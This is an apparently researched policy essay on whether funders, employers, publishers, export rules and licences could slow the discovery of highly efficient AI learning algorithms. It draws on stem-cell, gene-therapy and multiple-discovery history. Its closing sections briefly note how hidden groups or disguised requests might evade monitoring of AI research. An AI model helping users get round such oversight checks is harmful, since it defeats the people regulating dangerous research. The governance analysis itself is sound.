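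Almost nobody wants to create mirror life, which has greatly helped the campaign against it. Several scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to create it themselves, but no group is known to be trying now. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that it does not yet exist. It is too early to say whether the funders would keep their promises if a rival government or a drug company saw a use for mirror life.

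### Who pays for algorithm research

No funder has the position in AI that NIH had in genetics. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for most research on the largest models from revenue and investment. Government grants matter mainly in universities.

Universities are still worth covering, because some of the toy-model research that Steven Byrnes worries about happens there. A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI lists conditions on federal funding among the more promising ways to oversee advanced AI without a new law. If the National Science Foundation copied the NIH guidelines, a university that accepted its AI grants would have to review all research on learning algorithms done there, including a student's project on her own gaming card. The review committee would have to define dangerous work, which has proved difficult even for pathogens. Private foundations could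 set the same condition, as they have begun to do for mirror life.

Withholding funding would be a much weaker obstacle to this research than it is to creating mirror bacteria. Byrnes's upper estimate for the last stage before superintelligence is 30 person-years. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, that comes to $6 million, about 1 per cent of the lower cost estimate for a concerted mirror-life project. One wealthy sponsor could pay for it, or a few researchers could do the work while living on their savings.

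### Employers and their computers

A handful of companies control most of the very large clusters of AI chips, and anyone who wants to use one needs their permission. According to Scher, engineers at leading laboratories report that many ideas that work well in small tests do badly at scale. An employer that withheld chips could therefore keep a researcher from learning whether her idea worked at scale.

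Employers also have the practical means to enforce a rule, because they own the work computers, keep the code and can dismiss people. Besides automated code review, Scher suggests monitoring software on staff computers and secure offices where researchers cannot bring personal devices. Managers could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is going on. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, already look for customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency. They might look for forbidden training experiments in a similar way, although these would be harder to tell apart from permitted work.

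Employers have less motive than funders to enforce a licensing rule, because they could profit from a violation. NIH gained nothing when Cline broke its rules, whereas an AI company could save billions of dollars with a much more efficient algorithm. Employers would eagerly enforce a rule against leaks, but they would hardly enforce one against discovery unless a government gave them a reason to, for example by making executives personally liable.

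And an employer can only withhold what the researcher needs, which is not much if eight H100s or a gaming card will do.

### Conferences, preprints and company secrecy

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, new and interesting. NeurIPS, one of the largest, also requires authors to answer questions about possible harm to society and can send a paper to ethics reviewers. These checks were not designed to find algorithms that bring superintelligence closer, and reviewers would normally count a large saving in compute as a reason to accept a paper.

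A conference could start refusing papers on safety grounds, but it would usually act too late, because most AI researchers first post their work on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not review it or screen it for dangerous methods. A newcomer may also need an endorsement from an established author. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper there in June 2017 and presented it at NeurIPS in December. If the organisers had refused it, other laboratories would already have had it for months.

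The archive could hold back suspicious papers for expert review. Its managers would then face the problem that defeated redaction of the bird flu papers, which was deciding who may see the full version. The advisory board spent about five months on two manuscripts, and AI researchers write tens of thousands a year. An impatient author could also post the paper and code on a personal website. American export rules would not normally stop her, because they generally exempt software and data already made public, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

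Scher proposes that organisations doing high-risk research submit their results to officials before publication, perhaps with automated screening to save time. That could work for a company with a legal department, but academics, who often develop their code in public from the start, would have to change how they work.

Commercial secrecy already restricts publication more than any safety rule does. OpenAI left the model's size, compute and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Scher thinks that if the leading groups keep their methods secret, outsiders will have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind. That gap could narrow whenever an employee who remembers a method changes jobs. Some companies publish for commercial reasons, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has done with many of its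 training methods.

The following table shows how the three levers would affect some imaginary researchers if funders, employers and publishers all adopted rules against work on highly efficient algorithms.

| Researcher | Funder | Employer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student working on a university project at home | Covered if the grant conditions apply to the whole university | The university could discipline her, if it found out | Could refuse her a conference paper, but probably after she had posted a preprint |
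| Engineer at a large AI company | Investors could set conditions but have little reason to | Covered, though the company may want the result | Irrelevant if the company keeps the method secret |
| Scientist supported by a private foundation | Covered if that foundation has adopted the rule | Depends on where she works | Could refuse her paper, with the same delay |
| Programmer living on savings | Missed | Missed | Missed if he posts the code himself |

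These rules work only on people who want something an institution can withhold. Cline wanted more grants and Fouchier wanted a paper in *Science*. The programmer may want recognition, but he can get it by posting code that works. He might still want a job at an AI company. Companies could agree not to hire anyone who had published forbidden research, but they would be turning away the person their competitors most wanted to employ.

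## Stem-cell restrictions and the movement of research abroad

A researcher refused money or permission at home may find it in another country, as Martin Cline did when he treated patients in Israel and Italy. The best measurements of how research moves under restrictions come from work on human embryonic stem cells. The US government limited its funding for this work in 2001, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries encouraged it.

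### What the 2001 policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The company Geron paid for the work because Congress had forbidden federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Scientists grow the cells as "lines", populations that descend from a single embryo and keep dividing.

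On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing human embryonic stem-cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could easily follow the rule because they knew when each line was created. The policy made no research illegal. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) points out that it left private, state and local money unrestricted and opened the way for the first federal grants in the field. But a laboratory with both federal and private money had to keep its work on new lines physically and organisationally separate.

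Bush had spoken of more than 60 approved lines, but five years later Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted 21. Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made the lines harder to use in medicine. President Obama ended the restriction in March 2009.

### Scientists who moved

In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem-cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain because he thought political uncertainty threatened his research. Newspapers linked his departure to the new policy, but he had decided to leave before Bush announced it.

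Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 to find out whether others would follow. He invited 1,033 to take part, and 365 gave usable answers. He compared them with 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem-cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others. They were also 5.3 times as likely to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006).

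Receiving an offer does not mean a scientist moved, and universities compete for scientists in any fashionable field. Only about a third of the stem-cell respondents had worked with human embryonic cells. Levine's comparison between states is more convincing because it accounts for the field's popularity. Working in a state with its own laws against embryo research or cloning raised stem-cell scientists' estimates of how likely they were to leave by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

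The addresses on scientists' papers show only a brief rise, around 2003, in moves abroad by researchers on human embryonic stem cells, and the numbers were too small to be conclusive. Another study by Levine, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that scientists preferred countries with permissive policies. But among scientists in the United States, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

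### Work that grew elsewhere

Research can also shift abroad without anyone emigrating, if foreign laboratories grow faster. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) identified 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 whose authors had used or created human embryonic stem cells. The papers they analysed from 2002 onwards included 32 by American teams, 53 by foreign teams and 23 by international ones. They concluded that the United States was falling behind.

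However, American institutions were still entering the field. They made up 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines that were ineligible for federal grants. Most foreign scientists were therefore using cells that federally funded Americans could also use, so the ban on new lines can explain only part of the gap.

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and about 50 on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. American scientists had made a breakthrough in each field in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. The researchers then counted later papers that cited this early work, separating those by American and foreign authors. Leaving out their statistical adjustments, the comparison is:

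effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem-cell citations) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNAi citations)

Suppose American stem-cell citations grew threefold and foreign ones sixfold, while American RNAi citations grew fourfold and foreign ones fivefold:

(3 ÷ 6) ÷ (4 ÷ 5) = 0.625

In an example with invented growth rates, American stem-cell research would be 37.5 per cent below the expected level, close to the real estimate of 35 to 40 per cent. The actual shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

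American output was about 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, but a speech that August could hardly have caused most of the shortfall, because a paper typically appears six months to a year after the project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and they accept that uncertainty may also explain some of the later shortfall. A long argument over licensing AI research might likewise discourage people before any law passed.

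The total amount of research worldwide matters more than the American share when a rule is meant to prevent a discovery. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide stem-cell research relative to research on RNA interference.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, extended the comparison to 2010 and counted papers directly. They credited each paper to every country where it had an author.

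| Where authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because they also found an early lag, and most of the papers they counted appeared after it. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, Moon and Cho (2014) report that the American share rose from 22 per cent in 1998–2001 to 31 per cent in 2006–2008. But the first figure is based on very few papers. Vakili and colleagues count only 42 worldwide in the first five years.

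The creation of new stem-cell lines, which the policy targeted most directly, did shift abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho's finding that the American share of this work fell while permissive countries did more of it. They also describe interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity.

### Money from donors and states

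American research recovered mainly at institutions that could find other funding. At the 25 leading universities, output fell by about a third on average but returned almost to the expected level after 2003. Output at other American institutions fell by 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. Foreign partners also helped, and the number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad was below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards.

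In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, and the state's new institute did not award its first grants until April 2006. New Jersey, the first state to award such grants, had done so only four months earlier. State money therefore came too late to start the recovery, though it probably helped sustain it.

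The restrictions also changed where Americans did the research. Vakili and colleagues found that publications followed similar trends in states with early funding programmes and states with none until about 2007, then rose in the first group and fell in the second. In *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, Levine (2007) asked scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. States with permissive stem-cell policies made up 66 per cent of the answers from embryonic stem-cell scientists and 32 per cent of those from other biomedical scientists.

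Scientists in California often kept using older stem-cell lines even when they had state grants. According to *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, 171 of 185 studies that the state helped to fund between 2008 and 2011 used lines that had been eligible for federal money. Researchers who have learned to work with one material may keep using it even when a restriction no longer prevents them from using others.

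### Germany's law on work abroad

Germany restricted stem-cell research much more than the United States did. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to destroy embryos for their stem cells, but did not mention importing the cells. In 2000 the scientist Oliver Brüstle applied for a grant to work on imported cell lines, and after a long debate parliament passed the Stem Cell Act in 2002.

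*The German Stem Cell Act* (Taupitz, 2010) explains that the Act banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells unless a federal health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, approved the project. Applicants had to show that the research was important, that it could not be done with other cells, and that the cell line dated from before 1 January 2002. This approval was a research licence, and it was required regardless of who funded the work. Anyone who worked without one could go to prison for up to three years.

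The Act didn't make clear whether it covered work outside Germany. Suppose a biologist in Bonn designed an experiment, and a colleague in Stockholm legally carried it out on a stem-cell line from 2004. Some lawyers thought the Act applied only to cells in Germany, but others thought the biologist in Bonn could be guilty as a joint offender. Stafford, a journalist at The Scientist, reported that even advising foreign colleagues about new lines might lead to prosecution. Professors who were public officials faced an additional risk, because German criminal law applies more strictly to what officials do abroad.

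The German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, said in 2006 that it knew of scientists who had avoided or left human embryonic stem-cell research. Foreign groups also hesitated to include Germans in their projects. Germany produced 4 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells that Vakili and colleagues counted, but 8 per cent of those on other stem cells. This cannot all be attributed to the law, since many Germans disapproved of the research anyway.

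In April 2008 parliament voted by 346 to 228 to relax the Act. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2008) limits the Act to imports and to cells located in Germany, and moves the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. According to the Bundestag's explanation of the bill (2008), German scientists had previously risked prosecution for joining an international project even if they did not work on the cells themselves. Taking part from Germany in creating new lines abroad remained a crime under the older Act.

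### Whether the 2014 pause sent virus research to China

NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses, which paid for some work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, began on 1 June 2014, more than four months before the American funding pause of October 2014. The project summary already included genetic engineering of viruses and infection experiments in cells and mice. These dates do not fit a popular account of the origin of Covid, which holds that the pause drove risky virus research to Wuhan.

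The pause applied to American funding wherever scientists spent it, so they could not avoid it by using that money in China. That is why NIH reviewed EcoHealth's 2016 plan to test hybrid viruses. NIH allowed the experiments on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the parent virus.

The Wuhan scientists also had Chinese grants, which the pause did not affect, so they may still have gained ground while some American laboratories waited. The dates of the American grant don't show whether they did. NIH later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and did not receive them, which shows how little a funder can check from a distance.

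### What would hold or move algorithm researchers

A biologist who emigrates has to set up a new laboratory, but a researcher who needs eight H100 chips can stay home and rent them by the hour from a company abroad. A licence that applied only to computers inside the country would not cover her work. Lawmakers could instead copy Germany's original approach and regulate residents' research even when it takes place abroad. However, officials would struggle to detect the rented chips, and law-abiding researchers would be the first to stop working with foreign colleagues.

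Researchers who need very large computing clusters are easier to keep in a country, because few countries have such clusters and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. But a researcher whose method needed only a gaming graphics card could choose where to live based on laws, weather or family.

Colleagues may matter more than either. When Levine asked heads of stem-cell laboratories what would most influence a move, nearly 37 per cent chose the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15 per cent chose state research funding. An engineer at OpenAI or Google might be reluctant to leave a strong team for a country with looser rules. But a company could move the whole team, or open a foreign office and hire there, as RSA Data Security did in Australia to avoid the encryption rules.

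High pay also keeps people at the companies that can afford it. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no university could match. Such offers give the independent researchers whom Steven Byrnes worries about no reason to stay.

Visa rules can either encourage or limit the movement of researchers abroad. Among the junior stem-cell scientists in Levine's survey, 58 per cent were born outside the United States, and people with a home country to return to can leave more easily. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. A government that wanted to keep algorithm research under its own supervision would undermine that aim if it also made researchers harder to admit. However, a researcher who wants to avoid a licensing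 requirement by moving abroad needs another country to admit her.

The American stem-cell policy is a mild test of whether restrictions drive researchers abroad, since scientists could stay and legally find another sponsor. A criminal ban on algorithm research would give researchers a stronger reason to leave. If the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI researchers, both adopted one, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, researchers could no longer avoid the ban by moving from one to the other. Smaller countries could still attract people whose work needed little hardware.

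### Rules on knowledge leaving a country

A government can also restrict the knowledge itself. American export rules cover some technical information and source code, even when nothing leaves the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a company in California would need a licence to send a piece of source code to China, it also needs one before a Chinese employee on a work visa can read that code. It would not need one if the employee were a permanent resident of the United States.

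This rule would currently do little to contain a new learning algorithm, because most AI algorithms are not on the list of controlled technologies. The rules also exempt public information and the results of research that scientists intend to publish. A professor may therefore explain an efficient algorithm to a foreign student if the professor plans to publish it, but a company that keeps the same algorithm secret could need a licence if officials added it to the list.

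The United States has also restricted what its citizens do abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule could deter an American from joining a forbidden AI project in another country, but it would not stop foreign colleagues from finishing the project.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's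 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The licensing provision suggests that a laboratory might need permission before releasing a listed technology for the first time. Chinese officials could then examine a new algorithm before it spread, which American officials generally cannot do under their own rules. But if a researcher posted the algorithm without permission, the exemption for public technology might allow everyone else to share it.

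## Would others find the same algorithm anyway?

A common objection to restricting research is that somebody else will soon make the same discovery. If thirty groups are looking for an efficient learning algorithm and all are about equally close, stopping one of them changes almost nothing. Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, which supports this futility argument, but the argument is much weaker against a rule that stops most of the groups.

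### How often scientists repeat each other's discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents at nearly the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes these as the standard examples of multiple discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 such cases.

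The sociologist of science Robert Merton took the idea furthest. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished, and other scientists later rediscovered them. But Merton's claim is hard to test, because whenever a discovery had only one known discoverer, he could say that nobody else had had time to make it.

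Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable only when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, he warned, its solution may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Merton was advising against cutting supposedly wasteful duplication, but his argument also suggests that a government might delay the discovery of an algorithm by reducing the number of people looking for it.

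The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to explain the pattern with chance alone. Suppose many people could make a given discovery and each has a small probability of doing so. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events:

probability of k discoverers = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the average number of discoverers. In 1979 Simonton collected 579 multiple discoveries, and an average of about 0.8 fits them well:

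| Independent discoverers | Share of potential discoveries | Cases expected | Cases collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | – | – |
| One | 36% | – | – |
| Two | 14% | 435 | 449 |
| Three | 4% | 116 | 104 |
| Four or more | 1% | 28 | 26 |

Taken at face value, these figures count against the futility argument. Nearly half of the potential discoveries were not made in the period, and only about a third of those that were made had more than one discoverer.

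However, the first two rows are extrapolation. A list of multiple discoveries contains only things that people found at least twice, so it cannot show how many they found once or never. Simonton also tried versions in which scientists hear of each other's successes and failures, or differ in their chances of success. These fitted the multiple discoveries equally well but gave different estimates of how many potential discoveries nobody made. The lists also leave out near misses, because a scientist who reads that somebody has solved her problem will usually drop it.

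Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles, rather than historians' lists, for papers that had independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. They found that breakthroughs tend to have multiple independent discoverers, which supports Merton, but the number of discoverers had a longer tail than a Poisson distribution. This is a loose test of rediscovery, because two papers can displace a third without containing the same idea. It may still be the right test for a regulator, since a different algorithm that saved as much compute would cause the same problem.

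### Two cases from AI

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter in a neural network should change. Seppo Linnainmaa described its mathematical core in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed something similar in his doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at the method in the early 1980s. It became widely known only in 1986, through a paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

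No government could have prevented this by controlling one laboratory. A licensing officer in 1970 would have had no reason to examine a thesis on rounding errors closely. But sixteen years passed between that thesis and the paper in *Nature*, even though nobody was trying to slow the work down. Merton observed that published ideas often go unnoticed until somebody rediscovers them, and that repeated discovery makes other scientists more likely to take them up. A restriction that prevented some of the rediscoveries might therefore delay the use of an algorithm already in print.

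Reasoning models spread much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company did not publish the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But about four months later, on 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, released models with comparable results on mathematics and programming, along with papers describing their methods.

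OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked and that the results improved with more compute, so these were not independent discoveries in the way that public-key cryptography was, when American academics knew nothing of the earlier British work. That knowledge is valuable to a rival deciding whether to spend months on an approach that might fail. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried more elaborate methods, including a search through branching lines of reasoning, without success. A team that knows somebody else has solved the problem has a good reason to continue after such failures. Nobody can say how long the two companies would have taken without OpenAI's announcement.

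Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation can work well. In its own paper, DeepSeek reported that several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the company's new reasoning model, did better than a small model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

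Distillation copies a model's abilities but not the algorithm that produced them. If a company used a secret algorithm to train a strong model for a hundredth of the usual cost, a rival could copy some of the model's skills by training on its answers, but could not learn from them how the company had trained it so cheaply. The announcement that such cheap training was possible might help the rival more. A licensing authority that wanted to delay rediscovery would therefore have to control claims about an algorithm's efficiency as well as its code.

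### How much compute a rediscovery needs

Whether a second group could find the algorithm unnoticed depends partly on how much hardware the search takes. Barnett estimates from the experiments reported in the original papers that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer needed far less hardware. Its inventors' published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat all of those experiments in 28 hours.

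The newer methods in Barnett's data used much more computation. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10^22 operations, which would take eight H100s about eight months. The hardware that researchers used roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and anything the companies kept secret, so the real searches used more compute. But researchers who had plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett suggests that a strict limit on compute might push people towards methods that need less of it. The people who carried on after a ban would mostly have small clusters, so they would have a strong incentive to find the kind of algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects.

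Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small clusters are a serious handicap. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at several small sizes. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 to reach a better level. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain. That is a long extrapolation, because none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and better settings for the LSTM could reduce the gain.

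If the trend is right, someone testing such a method on a few chips would see a modest improvement and might abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms could even perform worse in small tests and better in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same research as annual rates of progress, about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes about eleven years at small scale and five at the largest.

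Barnett's results mean that inspectors could easily miss the early experiments, since Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are more encouraging, because a group that had to confirm its idea on thousands of chips would be easier to detect. The group might try to use a large cluster that inspectors already monitored, so Scher proposes checking the code of training runs on such clusters for unfamiliar methods. These checks could expose a discovery made in secret elsewhere.

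Most of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped small models about as much as large ones, but each gave less than a twofold gain. None resembles the algorithm Byrnes expects, which would bring an enormous gain on a gaming card. Its inventors would not need a large cluster, so inspectors would lose their best chance of finding them.

### How long a restriction might delay the discovery

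A simple model puts numbers on the futility argument. Suppose thirty groups are looking for the algorithm, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding it in any year, regardless of what the others do. Both figures are invented. The average wait for the first discovery is then:

1 ÷ (number of groups × yearly chance)

1 ÷ (30 × 0.02) ≈ 1.7 years

If a law removed 90 per cent of the effort, three groups would remain:

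1 ÷ (3 × 0.02) ≈ 17 years

| Situation | Average wait | Chance of discovery within five years |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty groups continue | 1.7 years | 95% |
| One group stops | 1.7 years, plus three weeks | 94% |
| 90% of the effort stops | 17 years | 26% |
| 99% of the effort stops | 167 years | 3% |
| 90% stops, but AI makes the rest ten times as productive | 1.7 years | 95% |

On these assumptions, the futility argument in the second row is correct, because a company that gave up the search on its own would delay the algorithm by only about three weeks. The next two rows use the two ends of Scher's speculative guess that a ban would leave 1 to 10 per cent of the effort in place. Even then, the three remaining groups would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding within five years.

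The model's least realistic assumption is that the groups are independent. They read the same papers, so if the problem is harder than it looks, it is probably hard for all of them. Suppose every group has the same yearly probability of discovery, which is equally likely to be 3.8 per cent or 0.2 per cent and so still averages 2 per cent. The chance of a discovery within five years is then 63 per cent with thirty groups and 23 per cent with three. The restriction still lowers the chance, but by 40 percentage points instead of 69.

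The groups might also all be waiting for the same missing piece, such as a measurement of how connections in the cortex change. Once a neuroscientist published it, each group might need only about a year on average to finish the algorithm. The first of thirty groups would then finish after an average of 12 days, and the first of three after four months. Removing 90 per cent of the effort would therefore delay the algorithm by less than four months, and it would have been more effective for the law to control the measurement.

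AI researchers build on each other's partial results, so a law that stopped publication would make every remaining group less effective. If each group's yearly chance of finding the algorithm fell from 2 per cent to 1, the average wait with three groups would rise from 17 years to 33.

The average wait also depends on which groups remain. Merton thought one scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists. Suppose five of the thirty groups each have a 10 per cent chance a year and the other 25 each have 0.4 per cent, which gives the same total as before. If three of the five strong groups ignored the law and everybody else obeyed, the number of groups would fall by 90 per cent, but the average wait would be only 3.3 years. A government would need to persuade or watch the few people most likely to succeed, and it may not know who they are. The American bomb project,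 for example, gave up on the gas centrifuge, which a group of prisoners in the Soviet Union later helped to make practical.

The same arithmetic applies after a discovery. If one group found the algorithm and kept it secret, one of the other 29 would find it after another 1.7 years on average. If only two other groups were still looking, the average would be 25 years. Secrecy therefore lasts much longer when few groups are searching, provided that nobody leaks the algorithm or reveals that it exists.

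### When AI systems do the research

A research licence restricts people, but AI systems are doing more and more of the research. If AI systems made the three remaining groups ten times as productive, the average wait would fall back to 1.7 years (last row of the table).

That comparison understates the law's benefit. Without the law, all thirty groups could use the same AI systems, and their average wait would fall to two months. The law would therefore delay discovery by about a year and a half, although discovery would still come sooner than at the present pace. The delay could be longer in practice, because lawbreakers might have to use weaker AI than the leading companies keep for themselves.

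A tenfold increase is also more than anyone has yet measured. A twofold acceleration, like the one METR estimated for Anthropic's models, would reduce the 17-year wait to about eight years.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this process could sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, but they stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising.

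Research can become tenfold more productive without passing that threshold. At 9 per cent a point, 27 points would be enough:

1.09^27 ≈ 10

Epoch AI originally set the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 150. Another 27 points may therefore not be far off, assuming each point continues to add as much.

The shortage of chips would limit how much of this a hidden group could use. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, while the rest went on experiments. Suppose a group with eight H100s spends half its time thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments. If AI did the first half ten times as fast but the experiments took as long as before, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast:

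1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The average wait would then be about nine years. Experts disagree about how severe this bottleneck is. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new designs that need large tests. Research on toy models is an exception, because it involves new designs that an AI agent might test in minutes. If Byrnes is right about where the algorithm will come from, the hidden group would be doing the kind of research that AI can speed up most.

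Lawmakers could make each licence holder responsible for everything their AI agents do and limit how many agents a project may run. That would work for a company that keeps records. For everyone else, the law would have to restrict the AI systems themselves. Scher mentions a treaty rule that would cap code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe to release.

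Companies that sell access to AI could also refuse to help with forbidden research. Many already run automated checks for other prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the checks covered every relevant chip would be much harder, and users might disguise their requests. The checks would also not apply to models that people had downloaded and ran at home. Governments could stop companies from releasing more capable models for download but couldn't recall those already released, so this part of a licensing scheme would have to take effect before open-weight models were good enough to do the research.
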